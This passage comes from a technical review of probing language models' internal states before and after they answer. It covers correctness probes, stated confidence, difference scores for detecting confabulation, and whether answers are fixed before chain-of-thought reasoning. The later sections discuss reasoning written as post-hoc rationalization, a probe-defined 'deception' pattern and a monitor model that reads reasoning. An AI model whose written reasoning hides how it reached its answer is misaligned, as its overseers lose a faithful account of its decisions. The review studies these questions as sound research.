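An ideal classifier would do at least as well with the answer as without it, since it would still have the question. The negative values therefore indicate how much error comes from training and testing the classifiers, and a gain of 2 or 3 points for a single model means little. Alnuhait and colleagues also combined the states of many tokens, often by averaging, which may have diluted the effect of a short answer. On MMLU, the question alone gave more than 90 percent accuracy for most models, which left little room for improvement. These high scores may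 come partly from the form of the questions, which the researchers had converted from multiple choice. They checked for such shortcuts with a classifier on word embeddings, which scored close to chance, but they ran this check only on MedMCQA and with one model.

Three studies from 2026 report AUROCs for linear probes at both positions, and all three find larger gains. Singh gave three models a passage and a question and used greedy decoding, so random sampling did not affect the English results in the table. *HARISSA* tested Qwen 3.5 4B on multiple-choice questions, with some randomness in the sampling. The model answered each question once with a few hundred tokens of text and once after thousands of tokens of reasoning.

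In the third study, *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, Kale (2026) averaged results over five open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, again with greedy decoding. Kale took the two states from separate prompts. In one, Kale told the model to estimate its chances without solving the problem, and in the other, Kale asked how likely its finished answer was to be right. Part of the gap Kale measured may therefore come from the wording of the prompts.

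| Questions and model | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| English questions with a passage, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.769 | 0.811 | 0.042 |
| English questions with a passage, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.771 | 0.837 | 0.066 |
| English questions with a passage, Mistral-7B | 0.755 | 0.894 | 0.139 |
| MedQA (medical), Qwen 3.5 4B, short text | 0.594 | 0.716 | 0.122 |
| MedQA, Qwen 3.5 4B, long reasoning | 0.572 | 0.812 | 0.240 |
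| MedMCQA, Qwen 3.5 4B, short text | 0.611 | 0.680 | 0.069 |
| MedMCQA, Qwen 3.5 4B, long reasoning | 0.645 | 0.716 | 0.071 |
| BBH (general reasoning), Qwen 3.5 4B, short text | 0.735 | 0.752 | 0.017 |
| BBH, Qwen 3.5 4B, long reasoning | 0.828 | 0.852 | 0.024 |
| Factual recall, average of five models | 0.696 | 0.756 | 0.060 |
| Logic, average of five models | 0.628 | 0.722 | 0.094 |
| Mathematics, average of five models | 0.634 | 0.668 | 0.034 |

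The later reading is better in every row, but the gain ranges from 0.017 to 0.240. Longer reasoning doubled the gain on MedQA but made almost no difference on MedMCQA and BBH. On BBH, a classifier that read only the text of the question reached 0.714 for the short answers and 0.805 for the reasoned ones, which means that much of the information that predicts success was in the question itself. On MedQA the same kind of classifier reached only 0.54.

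Mistral's large gain in Singh's study may come from answer length. Singh counted an answer as right if it shared enough words with the reference, which penalizes long answers even when they are correct. The state after the answer can carry information about how much the model wrote, so a probe could use length to predict which answers were counted as right. Singh also trained probes on clean Hindi or English and tested them on a mixture of the two. Probes on the state after the answer did better in all six comparisons, although two of the models got very few mixed-language answers right.

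### The gap also depends on the probe

Training can change the gap with little effect on the model's accuracy. *HARISSA* fine-tunes the model to make correctness easier to read at both positions. On the short BBH answers, this raised the early AUROC from 0.735 to 0.762 and the later one from 0.752 to 0.914. The gap therefore grew from 0.017 to 0.152, while accuracy fell by 1.5 percentage points. Across all the tests with this model, fine-tuning raised the early AUROC by at most 0.045.

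Kale improved the early probe without changing the model, by training it to reproduce the later probe's scores instead of the usual labels of right and wrong. This method, which Kale called future confidence distillation, raised the AUROC from 0.696 to 0.731 on factual recall, from 0.628 to 0.696 on logic and from 0.634 to 0.652 on mathematics. It closed more than half of the average gap in each domain, although the new probe still reads only the state before the answer.

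The averaging relation suggests why this works. A probe that predicts the later scores from the early state learns their average for each kind of question, which is what a good early estimate should be. The later scores are also a less noisy training target than single right-or-wrong labels. The method therefore extracts more of the information already in the early state rather than moving information back from the answer, and part of the original gap came from a poorly trained early probe. However, results were inconsistent when Kale trained a probe in one domain and tested it in another.

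Mrykhin and Malykh improved the early reading differently, by inserting a few trainable vectors into the model's input and tuning them together with the probe while keeping the model's weights fixed. Their early probe beat an ordinary linear probe on the later state in eight of nine combinations of model and dataset. The inserted vectors change how the model processes the question, so this early state differs from the one in a normal run. Still, a better probe can make the early reading more accurate than the later one.

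### Confidence that models state in words

Researchers can ask a model to state its confidence before and after it answers, even when its weights are secret. Kale borrows terms for these two judgments from research on human memory, as do Cao, Qin and colleagues (2026) in *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It*. They call the early judgment a feeling of knowing and the later one a judgment of learning.

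For the two closed models that Kale tested, stated confidence improved most in mathematics, and nearly all of that improvement came from Claude Sonnet 4.6. Its AUROC rose from 0.50 before it answered to 0.79 afterward, while GPT-5.4's rose from 0.72 to 0.75. For the five open models, the average gain in mathematics was about 0.03, slightly less than in logic and factual recall. Claude's confidence on logic questions became less informative after it answered, with the AUROC falling from 0.77 to 0.70.

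A later estimate should distinguish good attempts from bad ones at the same problem, which an early estimate cannot do. Cao and colleagues tested this by having Claude Sonnet 4.6 try each problem several times and rate each attempt. The ratings had a standard deviation of 0.270 across problems, but the median standard deviation within a single problem was only 0.048.

Such a small spread is appropriate when all the attempts at a problem succeed or all fail. But the ratings did not help when only some attempts succeeded. On a set of 100 problems, choosing the highest-rated of four attempts gave 44 right answers, the same as using the first attempt alone, although at least one attempt was right on 53. The later rating mostly reflected how hard the problem was, which an early estimate can also reflect.

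For Gemini 3 Flash, the early confidence was the better predictor, with an AUROC of 0.818 compared with 0.737 for the later confidence. Cao and colleagues based this comparison on only 100 problems, so the reversal may be partly due to chance.

### Training the two estimates on different targets

*CALIBER*, Finlay and colleagues' method, trains a model to state both estimates in one response. For each prompt, the model writes 32 responses, each with a confidence before the reasoning and another after the answer. If s is the share of the 32 that are right, and c is 1 or 0 for the response in question, the two rewards are

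reward for the early estimate = 1 − (before − s)²

reward for the later estimate = 1 − (after − c)²

The model also earns a reward for a right answer. Otherwise it could score well by answering badly and stating low confidence.

Finlay and colleagues argue that each estimate needs a target that matches the information available when the model states it. If the later estimate were trained on the group's success rate, its target in the example of answers A and B would be about 0.60 for both kinds of answer. The best strategy would then be to ignore the answer and repeat the early estimate, even though the later estimate should add information from the answer.

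The opposite mistake, training the early estimate on single right-or-wrong labels, does less harm. Those labels still average 0.60, so the ideal estimate does not change. But they are much noisier, with a variance of 0.24 for one label compared with 0.0075 for the average of 32.

To test the argument, Finlay and colleagues swapped the two targets and measured the expected calibration error of the later estimate. This error is the average gap between mean confidence and accuracy when answers are grouped into bands by confidence, with more weight given to bands with more answers. On TriviaQA, the error for a 7-billion-parameter model was 0.082 with matched targets and 0.128 with swapped ones. For a 30-billion-parameter model, it was 0.111 with matched targets and 0.256 with swapped ones. Matching also reduced the error on two other datasets unlike the training data. On mathematics problems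 similar to those in training, matching helped the larger model, but the smaller one had a slightly lower error with swapped targets (0.024 compared with 0.028).

The swap had less effect on how well the later estimate ranked right answers above wrong ones. The AUROC changed by less than 0.03 in seven of the eight comparisons, and it was higher with the swapped targets in two. A later estimate trained on the whole group's success rate can still rank answers well if most of the variation is between easy and hard questions. That fits Cao and colleagues' finding that confidence varied far more between problems than between attempts.

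Readers can also use the reported averages to check whether the two estimates agree over a whole dataset, as they should if both are calibrated.

| Model and questions | Average before | Average after | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, mathematics | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| 7B, TriviaQA | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| 30B, mathematics | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| 30B, TriviaQA | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.57 |
| 30B, SimpleQA (hard factual questions) | 0.88 | 0.45 | 0.05 |

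The smaller model comes close to the ideal on mathematics. Its confidence rose by 0.05 on average when its answer was right and fell by 0.08 when it was wrong, so the changes nearly canceled out over the whole set. On TriviaQA its confidence rose too much.

The larger model's early estimate stayed near 0.9 on every dataset, whether the model answered 82 percent of the questions correctly or 5 percent. On SimpleQA, its confidence then fell by 0.43 for wrong answers and 0.34 for right ones. Most of that fall corrects an early estimate that was far too high for all the questions, and only the 0.09 difference between the two falls helps to tell wrong answers from right ones. Anyone using a *difference score* to detect confabulation would have to remove the shared fall before interpreting the gap between the two readings.

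## Using the difference to detect confabulation

If invented answers changed a model's hidden state differently from remembered ones, a score measuring that change could detect confabulation without outside facts. Researchers have tested this directly only a few times, and the text or length of the answers could explain most of the positive results. An early and a late reading can still be informative together, but an invented answer and a remembered one can often produce the same pair of scores.

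### Subtracting scores and subtracting states

The simplest difference score subtracts one probe's output from another's:

D = s_after − s_before

Here s_before and s_after are the early and late estimates of correctness. Subtracting one from the other discards their level. An answer whose score stays at 0.9 and one whose score stays at 0.1 both have D = 0, even though the model probably knew the first answer and not the second.

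Researchers can also subtract the states themselves. The vector h_after − h_before records how much each entry changed, and two numbers summarize the change:

cosine = (h_before · h_after) / (‖h_before‖ ‖h_after‖)

distance = ‖h_after − h_before‖

The cosine depends only on the angle between the two states, and it is 1 when they point in the same direction. Suppose a state had only two entries, (4, 3) before the answer and (0, 5) after it. The difference would be (−4, 2), the cosine would be 15/25 = 0.6, and the distance would be √20, or about 4.5.

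Subtracting states gives a probe less than it might seem to. For a linear probe with weights w,

w·(h_after − h_before) = w·h_after − w·h_before

Training a linear probe on the difference between the two states amounts to applying one probe at both positions and subtracting the early score from the later one. A linear probe given both states side by side can weight them separately, so it can reproduce the subtraction or find something better. With little training data, subtraction may still help, because it halves the number of weights and removes some of what the two states share, such as the topic. But if the probe ranks two answers to the same question, h_before is identical for both and cancels out, so the ranking depends only on the post-answer states.

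In *What Am I Missing?*, Luo, Dahan and Zhu (2026) had Qwen3 models stop partway through a mathematics problem and write a question about their own solution. They used a small nonlinear probe on the model's internal states before and after this question to predict how often the model would go on to reach the right answer. The two states together predicted this better than either did alone.

Better prediction did not lead to better answers. The most selective version of the method used low probe scores to help decide when the model should get a reply to its question and rewrite a step. On the problems where this happened, accuracy rose by only 0.22 percentage points, because rewriting made correct solutions wrong about as often as it fixed wrong ones. The two states also came from before and after a question the model asked partway through a solution, so the experiment supports pairing states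 in general but does not test for confabulation.

### What the distance measures besides truth

The model's state changes during every answer, right or wrong. At the last prompt token, the model predicts the first word of its reply, and at the closing full stop it predicts the marker that ends the reply. States in the last layers mostly reflect the next token, so these two would be far apart even after a perfect answer. They also differ because they come from different tokens at different positions in the text.

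Answer length also affects the comparison. The state after "Hartford." can reflect only one word of reply, while the state after a long sentence about Hartford can reflect twenty. Wrong answers often differ in length from right ones, so a distance that reflected only length could still separate them and be mistaken for a detector of confabulation.

Researchers can reduce these effects by reading the later state at the same token after every answer, as Kumaran and colleagues did with a line break. They can also compare only answers of similar length, or remove the linear effect of length from each entry of the state, as Di Cicco did for prompts. At a minimum, they can check how well length alone would have detected confabulation.

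### States after a right and a wrong answer

In an early direct test, Duan, Yang and Tam (2024), in *Do LLMs Know about Hallucination?*, gave three LLaMA-2 models each question twice, once followed by a right answer and once by a wrong one. One question asked what happens to people who eat watermelon seeds. The right answer was that nothing happens, and the wrong one was that watermelons grow in the stomach. The researchers recorded the last layer's state at the end of the question (s1), after the wrong answer (s2) and after the right answer (s3). They defined an "awareness score":

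awareness = cos(s1, s2) − cos(s1, s3)

The score is positive if the right answer turns the state further from its starting direction than the wrong answer does. The table shows the average scores for 817 questions from TruthfulQA, a dataset about common misconceptions, and 1,000 from HaluEval, a dataset of right answers paired with invented ones. Each HaluEval question comes with a Wikipedia passage, which the researchers either left out or placed before the question.

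| Model | TruthfulQA | HaluEval, no passage | HaluEval, with passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 7B | 0.051 | 0.044 | 0.137 |
| LLaMA-2 13B | 0.039 | 0.085 | 0.144 |
| LLaMA-2-Chat 7B | 0.035 | −0.162 | 0.074 |

The TruthfulQA averages are all clearly above zero, but the effect on a single question is unreliable. Based on the reported t-statistics, the averages are only 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations above zero. If the scores follow a normal distribution, about 62 to 67 percent are positive, compared with 50 percent by chance.

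For the chat model on HaluEval without the passages, the effect reverses, and wrong answers changed the model's state more than right ones did. Duan and colleagues mark this result as not significant because they tested only for positive scores, but its t-statistic of −23.94 is much too far from zero to be chance. A detector that treated a small change as a sign of hallucination would have done worse than guessing here.

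The score also depends on instructions unrelated to the answer. On TruthfulQA, Duan and colleagues told the 7B base model that it was an expert before it read the right answers, and that it had limited expertise before it read the wrong ones. The average score rose from 0.051 to 0.098. When they swapped the instructions, it fell to 0.012. They conclude, plausibly, that the score follows the model's uncertainty. If so, a user's phrasing could cause a detector based on the score to miss a wrong answer or flag a right one.

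Some evidence suggests that the change in state contains a judgment of whether the answer is right. The researchers subtracted the state after each answer from s1 and found the main direction in which these differences varied, separately for right and wrong answers. They converted each direction into scores for possible next tokens. For the chat model on HaluEval, the ten highest-scoring tokens included "Correct", "YES" and "Right" for right answers, and "False" for wrong ones.

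The test provides little evidence about confabulation by the models themselves, because they only read supplied answers. The awareness score requires a right and a wrong answer to the same question, so it cannot classify a single answer. The answers in a pair can also differ in length, as the two about watermelon seeds do, which may account for part of the effect.

### Dependence between the question and the answer

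Chatterjee, Goel and Chakraborty (2025), in *HIDE and Seek*, compare many states instead of two. They suggest that when a model hallucinates, the states of its answer become statistically less dependent on those of the prompt. Their method, HIDE, needs no training and only one answer. It picks up to 20 key tokens from the prompt and the same number, n, from the answer, and takes their states at a middle layer. It measures the similarity of two states x and x′ with

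k(x, x′) = exp(−γ‖x − x′‖²)

The similarity is 1 for identical states and falls toward 0 as they move apart, at a rate set by γ. HIDE makes one table of similarities among the prompt tokens, X, and another among the answer tokens, Y, with zeros on both diagonals. The score is an adapted form of a standard measure of dependence, the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion:

score = (1/n²) · [ Σ_ij X_ij Y_ij + (Σ_ij X_ij)(Σ_ij Y_ij)/n² − (2/n) Σ_i x_i y_i ]

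Here x_i and y_i are the sums of row i in the two tables. The score is meant to be high when tokens that are alike in the prompt correspond to tokens that are alike in the answer, and HIDE treats a low score as a sign of hallucination. The original measure assumes that each x is paired with a particular y. HIDE selects its two sets of tokens separately, so it is unclear why, for example, the third prompt token should be paired with the third answer token.

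For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, HIDE reached an AUROC of 0.80 on SQuAD, 0.79 on Natural Questions and 0.73 on RACE (a set of reading-comprehension exams), but only 0.62 on TriviaQA. A method that samples five answers and compares their wording scored 0.62, 0.69, 0.69 and 0.81 on the same datasets.

Answer length could account for much of HIDE's success. If γ is very small, every similarity is close to 1, whatever the states contain. Each table then holds n(n − 1) values near 1, and the formula reduces to

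score ≈ (n − 1)/n²

| Key tokens used (n) | 1 | 2 | 4 | 7 | 8 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0 | 0.250 | 0.188 | 0.122 | 0.109 | 0.048 |

The published figures fit this formula closely. Chatterjee and colleagues report scores between 0 and 0.25, the same range as the formula. When they used a standard estimator that cancels out any constant similarity, the highest score was 2.74 × 10⁻¹¹, so the similarities must have been almost constant. HIDE also worked about equally well at every layer and for values of γ from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻³, as we would expect if it mostly counts tokens.

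The best cut-off between hallucinated and sound answers averaged 0.12. Under the simplified formula, a detector with that cut-off accepts answers with two to seven key tokens and rejects all others. This rule could do well on these datasets, because an answer counted as correct only if it closely matched a reference, and a long answer rarely matches a short reference. The states can still affect how HIDE ranks answers of the same length, since even tiny differences can change the AUROC. But the researchers compared HIDE with measures of uncertainty and agreement, not with length, so it is unknown how much the states contribute.

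Chatterjee and colleagues note that the formula always gives a one-token answer a score of 0, so HIDE rejects the correct answer "Greece" for the setting of *Captain Corelli's Mandolin*. They link HIDE's weak results on TriviaQA to such short answers. They also report that the score becomes unreliable when a model repeats the question in its answer, because the two sets of key tokens then overlap.

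### The "answer expectation" probe

The most direct test of a trained difference score comes from Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026), in *PARALLAX*, a comparison of 22 detection methods. One of these, which they call answer expectation, is a linear probe that receives

[h_after − h_before, cos(h_before, h_after), ‖h_before − h_after‖]

The two states come from just before and just after the answer. The researchers tested the probe on Llama-3.3-70B with six datasets. They write that in several of these datasets, the prompt contains both a correct and a hallucinated answer. To measure how much the text alone reveals about which answer is hallucinated, they built a baseline from the word overlap between the two answers, with more weight on rare words. The published formula gives one number per pair of answers and doesn't specify how the baseline scores each answer separately.

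The table gives AUROCs. The last column is for an ordinary probe that reads one layer's state at the last token of the answer.

| Dataset | Answer expectation | Text-only baseline | Ordinary probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval (general questions) | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.54 |
| MedHallu (medical) | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| Legal (court cases) | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.48 |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
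| RAGTruth (answers based on passages) | 0.57 | none | 0.46 |
| HaluBench (several subjects) | 0.97 | 0.77 | 0.91 |

Hussain and Kantarcioglu dismiss the first three results as artifacts, and they are probably right. The prompts in these datasets already contain the answers, so the pre-answer state has access to them. In the researchers' diagram of the format, each answer is also labeled "Correct" or "Hallucination". A probe could then succeed by detecting which of the two answers the model had just read, with no information about whether the model knew the facts. The researchers call these datasets teacher-forced, but supplying a ready-made answer is not the problem in itself, since Duan and colleagues did that too.

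Their rule for identifying artifacts is less convincing. It flags a method that scores within 0.05 of the text-only baseline, but they also flagged the answer expectation probe on MedHallu and Legal, where it beat the baseline by 0.29 and 0.08. A better reason for doubt is that word overlap is a crude measure, and a 70-billion-parameter model can match an answer to its copy in the prompt far more accurately than word overlap can.

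The researchers measured the size of the artifact for another of their probes, which uses differences between layers instead of between positions. On HaluEval, that probe's AUROC fell from 0.96 to 0.62 when the model wrote its own answers. They do not report the same check for answer expectation.

The results on the other three datasets are mixed. On TruthfulQA, the answer expectation probe did slightly worse than the text-only baseline and clearly worse than the ordinary probe. On RAGTruth, no method beat chance in a permutation test, which compares the real result with results for shuffled labels. Hussain and Kantarcioglu interpret this as a limit on what internal states can reveal, but they used only 500 examples. Observer-model probes trained on far more RAGTruth data did much better, so the small training set may explain the poor results.

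HaluBench gives the best evidence for a difference score. The answer expectation probe's AUROC of 0.97 is 0.20 above the baseline and 0.06 above the ordinary probe. But the researchers contradict themselves about where the method applies:

- They write that it requires answers in the prompt, and in an appendix that it does not apply to RAGTruth, yet they report scores for it on both RAGTruth and HaluBench, which they describe as free of such answers.
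- They mark the HaluBench result as "Validated" in one table, with a 95 percent interval of 0.948 to 0.980, but in another they give 0.91 as the best artifact-free score on that dataset.
- They list TruthfulQA among the datasets with answers in the prompt, and in two appendices among those where the model writes freely.

Readers need to know what the prompt contained to tell whether the 0.97 reflects the model's knowledge or another copy of the answer. Separate results for the pre-answer and post-answer states, from the same positions and layers, would also help. HaluBench covers several subjects, so a probe on the early state might score well just by recognizing subjects in which the model often fails.

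Results for the layer-difference probe suggest that subtracting the layers' states may not improve detection. Over twelve models, a version that received the states side by side had an average AUROC of 0.718 on TruthfulQA, compared with 0.669 for the version that received their differences. On HaluBench the two were almost equal, at 0.883 and 0.879.

### Reading the two scores together

Keeping the early and late scores separate preserves information that subtracting one from the other would lose. Each score can be high or low, which gives four combinations. The table shows how each combination could arise with and without confabulation.

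| Early score | Late score | If the model confabulated | Other explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | It recalled a related fact and gave it as the answer | It knew the answer, or the subject is one it usually gets right |
| High | Low | It recognized the name but lacked the fact, and the written answer does not fit | It usually gets the question right but sampled a wrong answer, or the early probe is too optimistic |
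| Low | High | The invented answer looks plausible once it is on the page | It worked out or recalled the answer while writing, or the early probe missed what it knew |
| Low | Low | It had nothing to go on, and the answer looks wrong | It refused to answer, or made a mistake on a hard problem |

Confabulation can produce any of the four combinations, so a rise or fall in the model's confidence does not identify it. The size of the change does not identify it either. In Finlay and colleagues' two examples, confidence changed more for the correct answer about Della Street than for the invented founding date.

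The early score may be unnecessary for predicting correctness, because the averaging relation implies that an ideal late estimate already reflects everything in the early one. The early score could still help detect confabulation, which depends on how the model arrived at its answer. For example, a low early score might identify an invented answer that happens to be right and gets a high late score. Testing this would require labels for whether the model knew the answer beforehand, which could be based on its consistency over many samples. The studies of difference scores described so far label answers only as right or wrong.

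Dividing scores into high and low also hides the uncertain cases in between. Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, found that these account for most disagreements in a related comparison. They examined two older models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J, on yes-or-no questions, science questions and true-or-false claims. One reading was the probability that the model would give a particular answer, which it computes from the pre-answer state. The other came from a linear probe on the state after the answer. They divided both scales into thirds and named three kinds of disagreement:

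- **Confabulation:** the model's output is confident and wrong, while the probe is uncertain.
- **"Deception":** the output is confidently wrong and the probe is confidently right. The researchers keep the quotation marks because they do not claim that the model intends to deceive.
- **Heterogeneity:** the output is more reliable on some questions and the probe on others.

Liu and colleagues define confabulation as a pattern of scores, so their definition is narrower than the one in this reference. Confident contradictions were rare on the yes-or-no and science questions and common only on the true-or-false claims, where the probe also made many confident errors. The models' outputs were right on 50 to 51 percent of those claims, no better than chance, and Liu and colleagues think a better prompt might have changed the result.

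Each reading also contained information that the other lacked. On the science questions, GPT-J's output was right 84.1 percent of the time and the probe 88.6 percent, but a weighted average of the two was right 90.5 percent of the time. Subtracting one reading from the other would have hidden this, because when both favor the same answer, the difference looks the same whether both are confident or both are unsure.

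### Confident errors that resemble recall

Some invented answers would probably get a high early score, because the model recalls something real about the subject. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* separates these errors from those with no such basis. The researchers had LLaMA-3-8B complete 12,293 factual statements. When the answer was wrong, they blocked attention to the subject's name and measured how much the model's next-token probabilities changed. If the change was larger than the average for right answers, they called the error an associated hallucination.

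The claim that Barack Obama was born in Chicago is an associated error, because the city often appears in texts about him. If a model has no information about Brenda Johnston, it might give Portland as her birthplace simply because Portland is a city, which is an unassociated error. The researchers found 1,406 associated errors, 7,381 unassociated errors and 3,506 right answers.

A probe on the state at the last prompt token separated unassociated errors from right answers with an AUROC of 0.93, but reached only 0.69 for associated errors. The probability of the answer reached 0.86 for unassociated errors but was no better than chance for associated ones (0.49). Results for a Mistral model were similar. A score taken before the model answers would therefore flag the Portland answer but often miss the Chicago one.

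Part of this similarity comes from the definition, since the researchers classified errors as associated when they depended on the subject's name as strongly as right answers do. But associated errors also responded much like right answers when the researchers altered the states at the name and at the last token, which were tests the definition did not use.

Associated errors, which are hard to detect, are more common for well-known subjects. Among the most popular third of subjects, 52 percent of the answers were right, 14 percent were associated errors and 34 percent were unassociated errors. Associated errors therefore made up nearly three in ten wrong answers about these subjects, compared with only about one in a hundred for the least popular subjects.

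It is not known whether the late score would reveal these errors, because the study's probes read the state before the answer. If the model detected the error after writing "Chicago", its score would fall from high to low. The difference would then expose the error, but so would the late score alone. If the model still accepted the answer, both scores would be high, as they would for a correctly recalled fact. This second outcome is probably common, because Gemma accepted most of its own wrong answers in Kumaran and colleagues' experiments.

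### Wrong answers whose score rises

A score can also rise without any improvement in the answer. In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) trained a correctness probe on models' first answers to trivia questions, then applied it unchanged to their answers later in the conversation. The probe's input was the last layer's states, averaged over the answer's tokens. After the first answer, the user either asked the model to answer again, said the answer was correct, or offered a different answer.

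When the user simply asked again after a wrong answer, Qwen2.5-7B gave a wrong answer again in 81 cases. The probe's score still rose by an average of 0.38, on a scale from 0 to 1. In 67 of those cases the model repeated its first answer exactly, and the average rise was 0.40. Since the wording of those answers hadn't changed, the increase must come from the context, which now included the model's first answer and the user's reply. The score also rose, by 0.64, when the user supplied the right answer and the model switched to it. Tran therefore thinks the probe tracks which answer the model is keeping to, not whether that answer is true.

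Tran found the effect in all 24 combinations of model and dataset when the probe scored the questions it had learned from, but it was less general on new questions. The probe separated right and wrong first answers to the original questions perfectly, so the wrong ones started with scores near 0 and could hardly fall. On questions the probe had not seen, the average score still rose by 0.32 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.20 for Llama-3-8B after the user asked again. The rise for Qwen2-7B was only 0.07, with an interval that included zero, and the score fell for Qwen2.5-14B, Mistral-7B and Phi-4.

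Tran compared two answers in a conversation, not the states before and after a single answer, but a difference score that applies one probe at two positions has the same weakness. A probe trained to detect correctness in one context may score differently in another for reasons unrelated to correctness. The shift can go in opposite directions in different models, so a correction measured on one model might make the score worse on another.

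The probe's rising score for errors also conflicted with the model's behavior. On the third turn, Tran let Qwen2.5-7B abstain if it was not confident. It abstained on 94 percent of the questions it had twice answered wrongly and 62 percent of those it had twice answered correctly, so it was still more cautious about its errors.

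## Whether the answer is settled before the reasoning is written

Some models write thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer. If a probe can predict the final answer from the model's internal state before the reasoning begins, the model may have chosen its answer first and written the reasoning to justify it. Dong and colleagues' probes predicted the option a model would choose after an explanation, which raises the same possibility.

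Being able to predict the final answer from the model's state before it reasons doesn't prove that the answer was already settled. Asked whether 91 is prime, a model might lean toward "yes" at the end of the prompt because 91 looks prime, then work out while reasoning that it equals 7 × 13. On a large set of such questions, the initial leaning will often be right, so a probe that reads it will predict most of the final answers. The reasoning would still decide the answer in cases where the initial leaning is wrong.

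This question involves four separate claims. An answer is *readable* if a probe can predict it from the state. The model *leans* toward an answer if it would probably give that answer without any further reasoning. It has *committed* to the answer if no further reasoning would change it, even reasoning that supports a different answer. The state is a *cause* of the answer if changing the state changes the answer. Reasoning is a post-hoc rationalization only if something other than the reasoning settled the answer, and showing that the answer is readable or that the model leans toward it is not enough to establish that.

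### Yes-or-no questions

In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) gave four kinds of yes-or-no question to five Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. The models judged whether a sentence contains an anachronism (such as an iPhone at the battle of Iwo Jima), whether a statement follows from a few premises, whether an action is socially acceptable, and whether a sentence about sport is plausible. Each prompt ended with "Let's think step by step:", and the researchers read the state at the colon with a difference-of-means probe for the final answer. They shuffled the options, so the probe could not succeed by predicting the letter A or B.

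They also tested how much the answer depended on the written reasoning. For each model and task, they took 50 correct responses and replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis or with an edited version that implied the opposite answer. The table gives the average gain in accuracy from reasoning, then the lowest and highest results among the five models.

| Task | Accuracy gained by reasoning (points) | AUROC before the reasoning | Answers changed by an ellipsis (%) | Answers changed by opposite reasoning (%) |
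|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 1.2 | 0.99–1.00 | 2–14 | 52–78 |
| Social judgments | −0.2 | 0.99–1.00 | 0–2 | 10–38 |
| Sport | 9.4 | 0.81–0.96 | 10–52 | 16–54 |
| Logic | 9.7 | 0.69–0.88 | 0–20 | 18–40 |

On anachronisms and social judgments, the early reading is almost perfect, and the models rarely need their reasoning to reach the same answer. This is good evidence that they lean toward an answer before they reason. On anachronisms, though, they aren't committed to it, because reasoning for the opposite answer overturned more than half of the correct answers in every model. Cox and colleagues describe the early answer as one that the model holds but can give up.

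The near-perfect scores may partly reflect how easy the questions are. A reader can guess how a competent model will answer a question about an iPhone at Iwo Jima, but Cox and colleagues did not compare their probe with a classifier given only the text of the question. When they converted the probe's directions into scores for possible next tokens, the top tokens for anachronisms included "impossible". The probe may therefore detect the model's assessment of the sentence, from which the answer usually follows.

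The logic results show the limits of testing a model by removing its reasoning. Removing it changed at most 20 percent of the answers, even though the early probe was much weaker on this task. The model can still work out an answer while it processes the ellipsis and the words that introduce the answer. The test therefore shows that the model could do without the written steps, but not that the answer already existed at the colon.

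Cox and colleagues repeated the probing on GPT-OSS-20B, a model trained to reason at length before answering. The probe exceeded 0.9 only on anachronisms. On the other three tasks, it did considerably worse than it had with the five smaller models.

### Decisions to act

Other researchers have found early signals of a decision in models trained to reason. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) studied tool calls, in which a model uses an outside program such as a weather service. They gave Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B two sets of requests with lists of available tools, and trained linear probes to predict whether the model would call a tool.

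Before the first token of reasoning, the best probes had an AUROC above 0.90 in all four combinations of model and dataset, and above 0.95 in three. The signal dipped about 5 percent of the way through the reasoning and was nearly perfect by the end. The decision decoded before the reasoning matched the one decoded at the end more than 80 percent of the time.

The dip may occur because the decision is harder to read from a state early in the reasoning, which is mostly used to produce the next word of a sentence. It doesn't mean that the model briefly lost its decision, since the pre-reasoning state stays the same throughout and later tokens can draw on it through attention.

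As with the yes-or-no questions, the prompt may reveal much of the answer. Some prompts offered no tools, so a probe could predict that the model would not call one just by detecting an empty list. Esakkiraja and colleagues don't compare their main results with a classifier that reads only the prompt, so it is hard to tell how much of the early AUROC depends on the model's own decision.

Mendi and Bent (2026), in *Why2Speak*, made that comparison for a different decision to act. Qwen3-8B read part of a group conversation and decided whether an assistant should speak or stay silent, for instance to correct a wrong fact. Before the reasoning, a probe for the model's decision had an AUROC of 0.664, compared with 0.631 for a classifier that read only the text. This difference is well within the reported margins of error. The probe's AUROC stayed close to the text classifier's through most of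 the reasoning, then rose sharply to 0.976 at the end.

The same procedure did find an early decision in a model that had one. Mendi and Bent fine-tuned a copy of Qwen3-8B to decide immediately, without reasoning. A probe on its state at the end of the prompt reached 0.997, compared with 0.621 for the text baseline. So the weak early signal in the reasoning model can't be explained by the method being unable to detect early decisions.

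Reasoning also changed the model's behavior, often leading it away from whatever choice it was leaning toward at the end of the prompt. Without reasoning, the original Qwen3-8B spoke in 98.9 percent of the cases where it should have stayed silent. With reasoning, that share fell to 23.2 percent, but the model now stayed silent in 57.9 percent of the cases where it should have spoken.

Mendi and Bent raise a separate caution about probes at this position, which applies to the 0.976 score. By the end of the reasoning, the model may already have written that the assistant should stay silent. A probe there can detect that written conclusion, so a high score doesn't show how the model reached it.

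### Recall questions and harder ones

The difficulty of the question seems to matter as much as the kind of decision. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared two multiple-choice datasets on two much larger models, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS (120 billion). A broadly trained model can answer most MMLU-Redux questions from memory, while the graduate-level science problems in GPQA-Diamond usually take several steps.

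They estimated the final answer at many points in the reasoning, in three ways:

1. An attention probe took a weighted average of the hidden states so far and predicted the answer.
2. They cut the reasoning off and made the model choose an option immediately.
3. Another language model, the monitor, read the reasoning so far and named the answer it pointed to, or replied that none was clear yet.

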